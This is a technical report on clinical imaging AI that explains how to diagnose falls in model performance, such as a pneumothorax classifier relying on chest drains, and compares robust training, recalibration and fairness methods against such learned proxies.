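*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses AI judges that assess other clinical systems, and much of its advice applies to automated labelling. Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases can show whether an update has changed its behaviour. Clinicians also need to review new cases, because the fixed set cannot show whether the judge is reliable for current patients. These cases need to include a random sample and a high-risk sample, each drawn from both accepted and rejected outputs.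 To check for reliance on drains, the reviewers would need to include undrained patients whose reports mention no pneumothorax, and to read the X-rays themselves, since the report may contain the same error as the model.

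## How can a learned proxy be told apart from other causes of a fall in performance?

When a model's performance falls, the hospital needs to know why, because the fix for one cause can make performance worse if the cause is something else. If a disease has become rarer, developers can restore calibration by rescaling the predicted risks. The same rescaling can make calibration worse if a new scanner has altered the images. If a proxy no longer accompanies the disease, rescaling leaves the ranking of patients as poor as before.

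The table gives the pattern to expect when each cause acts alone. The last column describes a counterfactual test that adds or removes the suspected proxy, such as a chest drain.

| Cause | Overall performance | Performance with and without the proxy | Calibration | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing proxy | Sensitivity falls, and usually AUROC | Sensitivity steady in each group, but the group sizes change | Risks too high with the proxy and too low without it; the errors may cancel overall | Prediction changes |
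| Different patient mix | Falls if cases are subtler, rises if they are more advanced | Can match the row above; the gap closes after matching for difficulty | Can remain good | Little or no change |
| Changed prevalence | Sensitivity and AUROC steady; positive predictive value changes | Same pattern in each group | Risks too high for everyone if the disease is rarer, too low if it is commoner | Little or no change |
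| Scanner or software fault | Falls, often suddenly | Falls in both groups, but only on the affected machine or software version | Usually worsens, in either direction | Little or no change; undoing the fault restores the prediction |
| Changed disease definition | Changes on the date of the new definition | Changes most in borderline cases | Risks too high if the definition is narrower, too low if it is broader | Little or no change |
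| Treatment feedback | Measured sensitivity and positive predictive value fall | Falls among treated patients, steady among similar untreated ones | Risks appear too high for treated patients | Little or no change |

Several causes can act at once, which makes these patterns harder to tell apart. The counterfactual test also detects reliance on a proxy whether or not that reliance caused the fall. A classifier that relies on drains gives the same test result in a year when its performance is steady. To attribute a fall to this reliance, the evaluator also needs evidence that drains have become a poorer guide to the disease.

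### Ruling out simpler causes

A fault in one scanner affects only that scanner's images, so the hospital can look for it by comparing results across scanners. To check the software, it can run stored images through the current version and compare the predictions with the original ones. Any difference must come from the software, because the images are the same. Guan and colleagues describe a similar study of GPT-4, a generative model, which chose a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later. Generative models can also give different answers from one run to the next, so a hospital needs to repeat the questions within a short period to learn how much of the difference is random.

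Clinicians can check for a changed definition by labeling a sample of recent cases under the old one. If performance returns to its former level, the definition explains the fall. A change in definition can have a large effect on measured performance, as Dutta and colleagues found when they tested Epic's second sepsis model under three definitions.

A model that predicts later events, such as readmission, can appear to perform worse because it prompts treatment that prevents them. This treatment feedback cannot explain a fall in a pneumothorax classifier's sensitivity if radiologists confirm the diagnosis from the same X-ray the model reads, because any treatment the model prompts comes after the X-ray.

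### Two routes from 87% to 59%

The hypothetical pneumothorax classifier from the first section had a sensitivity of 87% in the hospital that supplied its training data. Its sensitivity could fall to 59% because drains become rare or because an equipment fault makes every pneumothorax harder to detect.

| | Before | Drains become rare | Equipment fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pneumothorax patients with a drain | 80% | 10% | 80% |
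| Sensitivity with a drain | 95% | 95% | 63% |
| Sensitivity without a drain | 55% | 55% | 43% |
| Overall sensitivity | 87% | 59% | 59% |

A subgroup test on 100 confirmed cases is enough to tell the fault from drains becoming rare. After the fault, about 80 of the 100 patients have a drain, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity in those patients runs from about 52% to 74%, far below its original sensitivity of 95%. If drains have become rare, only about ten of the patients have one, and this low number is the main sign of that cause.

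The fault explains the fall but does not rule out that the model uses a proxy. The classifier still does 20 percentage points better on patients with drains, down from 40 before the fault.

The other pattern, in which subgroup figures are steady but drains are less common, is consistent with a failing proxy. It is equally consistent with a classifier that ignores drains, if pneumothoraces without drains are harder to see. Comparing pneumothoraces of the same size with and without drains can help to decide between the two explanations.

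A more direct, counterfactual test is to edit a drain into X-rays of undrained pneumothoraces. If sensitivity stays near 55%, the drain does not explain the gap. If it rises to 95%, the drain explains all of the gap, and a rise to 75% would suggest that the drain explains about half. Poor editing would make the estimate unreliable.

### Changed patients or a changed relation

Statistical methods can divide a fall in performance into parts. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate the effect of a change in the inputs from the effect of a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Let x be a patient's characteristics, and let L_old(x) and L_new(x) be the model's average error for patients with those characteristics in the old and new data. The method also defines a "shared" group, made up mostly of the kinds of patient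 that are common in both. The change in average error is then the sum of three terms:

1. average of L_old over the shared group − average of L_old over the old patients
2. average of (L_new − L_old) over the shared group
3. average of L_new over the new patients − average of L_new over the shared group

The intermediate averages cancel, so the sum is the new error minus the old one. The first and third terms measure the effect of seeing different patients. The second term compares the same kinds of patient in both periods, so it measures a change in how the model's errors relate to patients' characteristics.

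If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x in the old and new data, the shared group contains x in proportion to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). To estimate the averages, the analyst trains a classifier to tell old patients from new ones. If the two samples are the same size, each patient's weight is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the patient came from the other period, so patients who clearly belong to one period get little weight.

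In the drain example, x is whether a pneumothorax patient has a drain, and the error is the share of cases the classifier misses. The error rises by 28 percentage points both when drains become rare and after the equipment fault. When drains become rare, 35% of the shared group has a drain, and the classifier misses 31% of the whole shared group in both periods. The three terms are 18, 0 and 10 points, so the change in drain use accounts for the whole rise. After the equipment fault, the terms are 0, 28 and 0 points.

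The method correctly attributes the first fall to the rarity of drains, but it doesn't show why the model does worse without them. The terms would be identical if undrained cases were simply harder to see, so the matched or counterfactual test is still necessary.

The method's main assumption is overlap: the old and new data must contain enough patients of the same kinds. If every patient in the old data had a drain and none in the new data did, nobody could tell from the old data how well the classifier performed on patients without drains. Cai and colleagues used census data to show what happens when overlap is partly missing. They trained a model to predict employment using only people aged 25 or under, then applied it to the general population. The method attributed most of the fall in performance to its third term, which covers cases that were rare or absent in training. Training on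 all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

Too little overlap is a particular problem for images. If a classifier could separate old images from new ones as well as Zech and colleagues' network separated hospitals, there would be almost no shared group. Analysts can avoid this by using recorded characteristics or a short list of image features, but the result then depends on which ones they choose.

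The choice of x can reverse the conclusion about why performance fell. In the earlier example, the model detects only drains, and drains became rare among the hospital's pneumothorax patients but common among its heart surgery patients. The model's errors rose from 65 to 205 per 1,000 X-rays, while the total number of drains stayed the same. If x is drain status alone, the whole rise falls into the second term, as a changed relation between drains and pneumothorax. If x is drain status together with the diagnosis, the whole rise comes from a changed mix of patients, because the model is always right about two of the four resulting groups and always wrong about the other two.

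Cai and colleagues also allow x to be the features the model computes. A large second term then suggests that those features no longer relate to the label the way they did in training, as happens when a proxy fails. A new disease definition could produce the same result, so this does not prove that a proxy has failed.

### Several causes at once

Suppose drains become rare and the equipment also develops a fault, and sensitivity falls from 87% to 45%, a loss of 42 points. Whichever change is assumed to come first accounts for 28 of those points and the other for 14, and neither order is more correct.

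The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages the effect of adding each contributor across all possible orders. Here it assigns 21 points to each cause. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applies this rule to causal mechanisms, the processes that determine each variable from its causes. It estimates how the model would perform if only some mechanisms had changed, by giving more weight to earlier patients who resemble those expected under the changed mechanisms. It then averages the effect of each mechanism's change across all orders.

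The method requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. It also assumes that the data include every variable in the graph, that the mechanisms change independently, and that any value a mechanism can produce in the new data also occurred in the old. The graph is a strong requirement because it generally can't be learned from data alone. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model's performance falls by the same amount whether x causes y and x has shifted, or y causes x and y has shifted. The fall should be attributed to x in the first case and y in the second, but only knowledge of the process that generated the data can show which case applies.

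The assumed causal direction matters in medicine because it is often debatable. When Zhang and colleagues studied tumour detection in tissue images from five hospitals, they assumed that the image determines the label, because pathologists label what they see. Their method attributed most of the loss of accuracy between hospitals to differences in the images. One could instead draw the graph from tumour to image, since tumours change how tissue looks. The candidate causes would then be differences between hospitals in how common tumours are and in how tissue looks with and without them.

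Their other medical test used a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They removed many older patients from a Midwestern American dataset to create a known shift, trained the model on the remaining patients, and applied it to 250 patients from the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in the Brier score to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data then reduced the rise by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on the few Southern patients or on the two datasets combined. The test shows that the method can detect a shift the researchers created, but the 29.5% figure remains unconfirmed because nobody knows the true share.

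A causal graph can also include hospital policy. Guan and colleagues describe a pneumonia risk model that failed at a new hospital, and causal analysis linked the failure to different rules for admitting patients to intensive care. A model that follows clinicians' decisions is vulnerable to such differences in policy.

### Methods that need no causal graph

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the fall in performance in two stages, without needing a full causal graph. The first stage splits the fall into three parts, due to changes in baseline characteristics (such as age), changes in the other inputs, and changes in the outcome. The second estimates how much each variable contributes to the last two parts by testing how well a change in only that variable's distribution, or its link to the outcome, would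 reproduce the pattern of losses across patients.

Researchers tested the method on a model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Developers had trained it on general patients, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 53% on patients with heart failure. Comparing averages helped little because nearly every variable differed between the two groups. The method attributed most of the fall to changed inputs, and ranked two diagnoses related to drug use and mental health highest. Clinicians found this plausible, since more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. Even with 3,750 records from each group, the researchers could not tell which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

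*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method for finding losses in accuracy that an average hides. SHIFT first tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more accuracy than a chosen tolerance. If one has, it tests which variables could explain the loss.

In their clinical case, a readmission model moved from an academic hospital to one that serves many patients with little or no insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as the leading explanation for both the changed inputs and their changed relation to the outcome. This led the researchers to suspect that the variable was defined differently at the two hospitals, and they found that it had been extracted differently from each hospital's records. After they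 corrected the extraction, changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup. The problem resembled the failure of a proxy, because an input the model relied on had changed meaning, but the remedy was to correct the data rather than the model.

SHIFT treats a variable as a possible explanation when the test fails to rule it out. A small hospital may therefore receive a long list of possible explanations, because a small sample can rule out very little. Finding the affected subgroup also takes a lot of data. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, Singh and colleagues detected a subgroup whose outcome relation had changed in 56% of trials, more often than the two methods they compared it with. They set the smallest subgroup of interest at 5% of patients. Undrained pneumothoraces might appear in only 1% of chest X-rays, so finding them would need a lower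 limit and even more data.

### Changed prevalence or changed images

Unlike the methods above, which all need confirmed outcomes from the new period, the method in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, works without them. It classifies a shift as a change in prevalence, a change in the images, or both. It uses two detectors because each misses shifts that the other finds. In an earlier version, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis* (2024), a detector that compared only the model's predictions found fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women in chest X-ray data.

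The method has four steps:

1. Compare the model's predictions on new and reference images, and separately compare image features from a general-purpose network. Continue if either comparison finds a difference.
2. Estimate the new prevalence from the predictions, and resample the reference images to match it.
3. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, report a change in prevalence.
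4. If the difference remains, compare the predictions again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, report both kinds of change. Otherwise, report a change in the images alone.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on three sets of images: Spanish chest X-rays from two scanners, labelled for pneumonia; American mammograms from six scanners, labelled for breast density; and retinal images from the United States, India and France, labelled for diabetic retinopathy. They created shifts by resampling the images, for example to raise the prevalence of pneumonia from 4% to 20% or to change the proportion that came from each scanner.

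With 500 new images, or 250 mammography exams, the method correctly identified changes in prevalence in an average of 91% of trials, changes in the images in 87%, and combined changes in 75%. These are good results for a method that needs no new diagnoses, but the shifts were artificial. The method also counts changes in the patients as changes in the images, so it cannot distinguish a new scanner from a higher proportion of women. The researchers suggest adding recorded information about patients and equipment to separate these causes.

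This method can estimate prevalence wrongly when a proxy fails. For example, the drain-only model might be used in a hospital where 10% of X-rays still show a pneumothorax, but the share of those patients with a drain has fallen from 80% to 10%. Drains now appear in 5.5% of all images instead of 12.5%. The second step assumes that pneumothorax images look as they did before, with drains in 80% of them and in 5% of the others. A prevalence of about 0.7% would then produce the observed number of drains, so the method estimates 0.7% when the true prevalence is 10%.

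Resampling the reference images to a prevalence of 0.7% makes the predictions match again. So if the samples are large enough to trigger the alarm, the method will indicate a change in prevalence, alone or combined with a change in the images, although prevalence has not changed. Rescaling the risks on this basis would be dangerous because it would reduce the predicted risk for patients without a drain from 2.3% to about 0.1%, when 9.5% of them have a pneumothorax. Having a radiologist read a few hundred randomly chosen X-rays would expose the mistake.

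### When nobody has recorded the proxy

None of these methods can identify a proxy that nobody has measured. Suppose the hospital records patients' age and sex but not whether they have a drain, and the mix of ages and sexes has not changed. The decomposition by Cai and colleagues then gives 0, 28 and 0 points for the fall from 87% to 59%, whether the cause was the disappearance of drains or the equipment fault. In both cases, the fall appears as an unexplained change in the relation between patients' characteristics and the model's errors.

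A method can detect that the relation between inputs and outcome has changed without identifying the cause. Cai and colleagues demonstrated this with an employment model that they trained in West Virginia without data on education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Their method attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between inputs and outcome, but did not identify education as the cause. An analyst would have to think of education and collect the data. Adding education to the model raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Feng and colleagues list omitted variables, measurement error and different outcome definitions among the possible reasons for such a change. The Shapley method of Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem only by assuming that no variable is missing.

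Some tools can narrow the search. The first stage of SHIFT can work on unnamed image features, so it could identify a group of X-rays on which the classifier has become worse, and a radiologist could then look for something they have in common. Guan and colleagues also describe a system in which a large language model generates possible causes for a decline in a model's performance. Chest drains might well be among them, but someone would still have to record which patients have one to test that explanation.

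## Do training methods designed for distribution shift prevent proxy learning?

Several types of training method aim to keep a model accurate when patients, hospitals or equipment change. A developer who has recorded a possible proxy, such as which patients have a chest drain, can use that information during training. In studies of chest X-rays, some of these methods greatly reduced reliance on a known proxy. They protect much less well against a proxy that nobody has recorded, or one that accompanies the disease at every training hospital.

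### What each method changes

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss (a measure of prediction error) over all training cases. This average is the sum of p_g × L_g(f) over all groups, where p_g is the share of training cases in group g and L_g(f) is the average loss of model f in that group. A rare group has a small p_g, so it has little influence on training.

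Suppose a model could learn either of two rules for detecting pneumothorax. The first, used by the hypothetical classifier from the first section, misses 5% of cases with a drain and 45% of cases without one. The second ignores drains and misses 15% of cases in both groups. If 80% of pneumothorax patients have drains, the average miss rates are 13% and 15%, so ordinary training selects the first rule. In an emergency department where 10% of pneumothorax patients have drains, the first rule misses 41% of cases and the second still misses 15%.

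Rebalancing changes the shares p_g by repeating cases from the rare combinations of disease and proxy, or giving them more weight, until all combinations count equally. This raises the share of disagreement cases in training. When drained and undrained cases count equally, the average miss rate is 25% for the rule that relies on drains and 15% for the rule that ignores them, so training favors the rule that ignores them.

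Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average with the worst group:

minimise over f: max over g of L_g(f)

In the example, group DRO compares 45% with 15%. It guards against any change in the proportions of the groups, because no mixture of groups can have a higher average loss than the worst group. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies the method to patients grouped by which tests their doctors ordered, since the proportions of these groups may change with clinical practice. Group DRO does not guard against changes within a group, such as smaller pneumothoraces among undrained patients.

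Two other methods start from an ordinary model. Just Train Twice (JTT) treats the model's mistakes as likely disagreement cases, repeats them in the training set and trains a second model. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the first model's features and retrains only its last layer on balanced data. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) explains that DFR assumes the model has already learned useful features from ordinary training.

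Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) compares training sites to find features on which the same final classifier is best at every site. Suppose 64% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax at one hospital and 8% at another. No single weight for the drain is best at both, so IRM favours features that exclude the drain. If doctors at all the training hospitals insert drains at the same stage of treatment, IRM does not penalise a model for relying on them.

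Adversarial removal is meant to erase the proxy from the features. It reverses the gradient that a proxy-predicting head sends to the feature extractor, so the extractor learns to minimise L(disease) − λL(proxy). Brown and colleagues did this for age in shortcut testing.

Feature disentanglement keeps the information about the proxy but stores it separately. It divides the features into z₁, which predicts the disease, and z₂, which predicts the proxy. Training minimises both prediction losses plus λD(z₁, z₂), where D measures the statistical dependence between the two parts.

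| Method | What developers need in advance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Disease labels only |
| Rebalancing, group DRO | The identity of the proxy, and a record of which training patients have it |
| JTT | No proxy labels for the full training set, but the first model's mistakes must point to the right cases |
| DFR | Proxy labels for a smaller, balanced set |
| IRM | Several training sites where the proxy's link to the disease differs |
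| Adversarial removal, disentanglement | The identity of the proxy, and a record of it for training patients |

### General benchmarks

For several years, the best-known comparison of these methods suggested that they achieved little. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets, each divided into "domains" such as photographs and sketches. It compared nine methods, including group DRO, IRM and adversarial removal, by training 45,900 networks with one domain hidden at a time. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the rest. On PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result the paper cites.

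Most of these methods have settings, such as λ, that someone must choose. A developer with no data from the new hospital has to choose them using data from the old hospitals, where the proxy still helps prediction. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to make this choice.

Later results are mixed. *ERM++* (2023) improved ordinary training by more than 5% through better tuning, and outperformed the specialised methods of the time. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training scored 83.8% on PACS, IRM 81.1% and the newer SAGM 86.4%. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains of two to four percentage points for its own method when most of the network is frozen. When the researchers trained the whole network and held out the photographs, their method,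 ordinary training and IRM all scored between 95.0% and 95.2%. However, *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) found IRM significantly better than ordinary training on an eye disease benchmark.

The benchmark *WILDS* (2020) includes a medical task, Camelyon17, in which a model detects tumour in small patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes 302,436 training patches from three of the hospitals and 85,054 test patches from another. The hospitals probably differ mainly in how they stain tissue. Tumour and normal patches are equally common in both the training and test sets. If they are also equally common within each training hospital, the stain does not predict tumour and cannot act as a proxy for it. The task would then test whether a model still works with new equipment.

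*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) improved results on Camelyon17 by adapting models to images from the new hospital using the models' own predictions. This may work for a change of stain, which affects every image. But if a model relies on a proxy that fails at the new hospital, learning from its own predictions could reinforce its errors.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* raises the same objection to many popular benchmarks, concluding that ordinary training often outperforms methods designed for distribution shift because the test sets contain no harmful change in a proxy. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on new data. A failing proxy produces the opposite pattern, as in the pneumonia experiment by Zech and colleagues. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution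 Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that averaging over a mixed test set can hide such failures, and identifies coherent subsets in which higher accuracy on familiar data no longer goes with higher accuracy on new data.

The methods differ far more on datasets built around a proxy, such as CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a proxy for hair colour. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 47.7% for ordinary training, 81.5% for JTT and 89.3% for group DRO. On a version with a shift inside the minority group, group DRO reached only 59.8%. Poor results on DomainBed are therefore weak evidence that a method fails against proxies. A method that does well on CelebA may still fail when the patients within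 a group change too.

### Sex as a proxy for fluid around the lung

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several of the methods on CheXpert X-rays. They selected training images so that a patient's sex correctly indicated whether the patient had pleural effusion in 95% of cases. They then tested the models on a balanced set, in which sex and diagnosis were unrelated, and on an inverted set, in which the training pattern was reversed in 95% of cases. They also measured how accurately a simple classifier could predict sex from the features used for the diagnosis, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

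| Training | AUROC, balanced test | AUROC, inverted test | Accuracy of predicting sex from the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial removal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Adversarial removal and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% |
| Disentanglement (distance correlation) | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Disentanglement (distance correlation) and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
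| Disentanglement (mutual information) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

On the inverted set, ordinary training did slightly worse than guessing, and plain rebalancing recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with distance correlation, a measure of dependence that is zero only for independent variables. On these X-rays, the combination beat rebalancing alone by 0.01, far less than the variation between training runs. Its advantage was clearer on retinal scans to which the researchers had added an artificial pattern, where the AUROC on the inverted test was 0.74 for ordinary training, 0.90 for rebalancing and 0.98 for the combination. Minimising mutual information, another measure of dependence, worked about as well but took much longer to train.

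A third version of disentanglement, based on maximum mean discrepancy, did poorly. The researchers suggest that the measure is sensitive to how the features are distributed. The formula may be a more basic problem, because it checks whether z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution. Two copies of the same features would pass that check while being completely dependent on each other.

The researchers trained small networks from scratch and represented each image with only four numbers, so the methods may rank differently on larger models. The benefits also depended on how often the proxy matched the label. On handwritten digits, the methods offered no substantial gain until the two matched in more than 85% of training images, but on the X-rays, several methods already helped when they matched in 70% to 85%.

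### Whether fairness carries over to new hospitals

The largest clinical test of these methods concerns age, race and sex. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, covering every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. For each disease, they defined the fairness gap as the difference between two demographic groups in the share of cases missed. For models that identify normal X-rays, they used the share of ill patients wrongly cleared.

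The corrections worked on new images from the training hospital. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a fairness gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and adversarial removal produced models that closed this gap and had a similar AUROC.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC at the training hospital also had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness did not transfer reliably. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the internal and external fairness gaps was negative in five and weakly positive (below 0.5) in three more. It was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, where models that were fairer at the training hospital tended to be less fair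 elsewhere.

The researchers also compared ways for a developer to choose a model without external data. Among models with acceptable accuracy, choosing the one whose features revealed the least about the attribute gave a smaller average external gap than choosing the one with the smallest internal gap. Adversarial removal had the smallest average external gap of the six methods.

The reported p-values for these comparisons, such as 10⁻⁹⁴, make the results look more certain than they are. The averages cover 42 external settings, too few for a rank test to give a value that small, so the researchers probably applied the test to their 1,000 random resamples of the results. The settings also overlap in datasets and tasks. The direction of the result is still credible, because two measures of encoding and the comparison of training methods all support it.

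In a smaller study, *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), a version of group DRO reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.835 on CT scans from several centres, compared with 0.804 for ordinary training with class weights. Changing one setting lowered the group DRO score to 0.726. The model also kept failing on scans from one centre, probably because that centre's scanner or imaging protocol was unlike any other in training. The researchers acknowledge that reweighting cannot supply information about kinds of images missing from the training data.

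### How encoding can matter and still be a poor measure of use

The advice to choose models that encode less about demographics seems to conflict with Brown and colleagues' finding that models that encode age equally well can differ greatly in how much age affects their errors. Müller and Berens's results show the same for sex. A classifier could predict sex from the features about equally well after rebalancing (67%) and after adversarial removal (69%), but the AUROC on the inverted test was 0.84 with rebalancing and 0.64 with adversarial removal. On the handwritten digits, rebalancing raised the AUROC on the inverted test from 0.88 to 0.97, even though it made the proxy slightly easier to read from the features.

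Both findings can hold because predictions can depend on sex only if the features contain information about it, but even then they don't have to.

A model that uses an attribute can also look fair by coincidence. Suppose a model raises its risk estimate for women and lowers it for X-rays from portable machines, and women at the training hospital have portable X-rays more often than men. The two effects may cancel there, leaving a small internal fairness gap. They no longer cancel at a hospital where portable X-rays are equally common in both sexes. A model that encodes neither attribute avoids this problem. Low encoding can therefore predict external fairness across many models and hospitals, even though it is a poor measure of how much any one model uses the attribute.

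A developer choosing among equally accurate models without external data can reasonably use low encoding as a tie-breaker, but high encoding alone is not enough reason to reject a model that performs well on disagreement cases.

### Correcting the output for chest drains

If a model's features contain signs of the disease as well as the proxy, correcting its output may be enough. In September 2026, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* tested this on pneumothorax classifiers. Ordinary training calibrates a model to the prevalence among patients with and without a chest drain, so it learns that pneumothorax is more likely in patients who have one. The study's method recalibrates the model's output separately for each group, as though the disease were equally common in both.

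In the training data, 75% of the images with pneumothorax and 25% of the others showed a drain. If there are equal numbers of images with and without pneumothorax, its prevalence is 75% among patients with a drain and 25% among the rest. Adjusting the predictions to a prevalence of 50% in both groups divides the predicted odds of disease by three for patients with a drain and multiplies them by three for the rest. A predicted risk of 75% for a patient with a drain then becomes 50%, as does a predicted risk of 25% for a patient without one.

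The researchers used two tests. In the aligned test, every pneumothorax patient has a drain and nobody else does. The misaligned test contains only disagreement cases. On CheXpert, an ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 0.995 on the aligned test and 0.23 on the misaligned test. After recalibration, both were 0.73. The aligned score fell by more than a quarter, as is expected when a model stops benefiting from the drain, although the paper's discussion describes the result as an improvement on both tests.

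The researchers conclude that the features still contained signs of disease and that the final layers were the main problem. Their recalibration method also beat last-layer retraining (DFR), with a harmonic mean of the two AUROCs of 0.73 compared with 0.56. The ordinary model scored 0.37. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which used small datasets, found DFR weaker than group DRO in most cases. Corrections based on explanations of the model's predictions produced larger gains than either.

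Recalibration does less for some hospitals than the rise from 0.23 to 0.73 suggests. A recalibration curve that always rises keeps patients in the same order within each group, so it changes only how patients with drains rank against patients without them. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain, the AUROC would stay the same. Recalibration would raise these patients' predicted risks and put more of them above a fixed alert threshold, which would increase both sensitivity and false alarms.

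The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. In this study, an automatic detector supplied that information for CheXpert, and the researchers discarded images for which its results were uncertain. The test set had only 100 images, so the scores are imprecise.

Foundation models did not avoid the problem. A classifier based on MedSigLIP, with its image network frozen, had an AUROC of 0.89 on the aligned test and 0.57 on the misaligned test. After recalibration, the AUROCs were 0.76 and 0.87. The recalibration may have overcorrected, since the model now did better when the drain pointed to the wrong answer. Further training is not guaranteed to solve the problem either. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) found that fine-tuning a foundation model with the ordinary loss worked less well on shifted biomedical images than the paper's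 own method, which keeps the model frozen.

### The cost of removing an attribute

Some attributes are real causes of disease. Yang and colleagues give the example of sex and breast cancer. They argue that a model's reliance on such an attribute should match its true effect, which may be above zero.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of older patients and 2% of younger ones, and the two groups are the same size. An X-ray shows a sign that is five times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. By Bayes' rule, the risk is 36% for an older patient with the sign and 9% for a younger one. A model that cannot use age gives both of them 24%, which is too low for the older patient and too high for the younger one.

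The same conflict appeared in the large X-ray study. Among models that identify normal X-rays, those with a smaller fairness gap between age groups tended to have a larger calibration gap (a correlation of −0.85) and lower F1 scores. When a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect model generally cannot meet three conditions at once: it is calibrated in both groups, sick patients get the same average score in both, and healthy patients do too. Developers therefore have to decide which conditions matter more for the intended use.

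Müller and Berens warn that a model may switch to another proxy once training suppresses the first, as Hill and colleagues found with knee X-rays. A group DRO model that performs equally well on images with and without drains may still rely on signs of a portable machine.

Adversarial training may also leave the proxy in place when it targets differences between hospitals rather than the proxy itself. According to *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), methods that make features look alike across sites often align the proxy instead of the features that cause the label. A drain looks much the same in every hospital, so removing information about the hospital would still let the model use the drain.

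### Using a robust model as a comparator

A robustly trained model can be useful even if it is not accurate enough to replace the original. If the two models differ mainly in how much they rely on a drain, the original may be using the drain for the patients on whom they disagree. Comparing the two models is therefore a practical version of the disagreement monitor, which otherwise needs an ideal model that uses only the lung.

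The two rules from the start of this section show how the comparison works. Among 1,000 pneumothorax patients, 800 of whom have drains, the original finds 870 cases and the comparator finds 850. The results below assume that the two rules' errors are independent within each group.

| | With a drain | Without a drain | Share without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pneumothorax patients | 800 | 200 | 20% |
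| Only the original finds the case | 114 | 16 or 17 | 13% |
| Only the comparator finds the case | 34 | 76 or 77 | 69% |

The comparator is slightly less accurate overall, but most of the cases it alone finds have no drain. A radiologist reviewing those cases would soon notice the pattern. If drains were about equally common in both kinds of disagreement, the evaluator would have to look for another explanation.

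Disagreement alone does not show which model is wrong. Two ordinary models that differ only in their random seed also disagree, so the evaluator needs to know how often that happens and whether drains are involved. The comparator may be wrong, particularly if its correction went too far, as may have happened with MedSigLIP. The correct diagnosis has to come from a radiologist or a later test, and the evaluator can run a counterfactual test on the disputed images to check whether the drain changes the original model's prediction.

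The comparator also shares any proxy that its training did not address, such as signs of a portable machine. JTT is the closest established method because it also uses a model's mistakes to find hidden groups, but it does so to train a better model. The robust training studies described here measured their models' performance but did not test them as comparators in a working hospital.

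## What monitoring do regulators require, and does it look for proxies?

Device law in the United States, the European Union and Great Britain makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for monitoring a clinical AI product after sale. All three require the manufacturer to report serious harm, and the EU and Great Britain also require it to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the product is in use. None requires a test for a learned proxy, so a manufacturer can meet its written duties without comparing, for example, the product's performance in patients with and without a chest drain.

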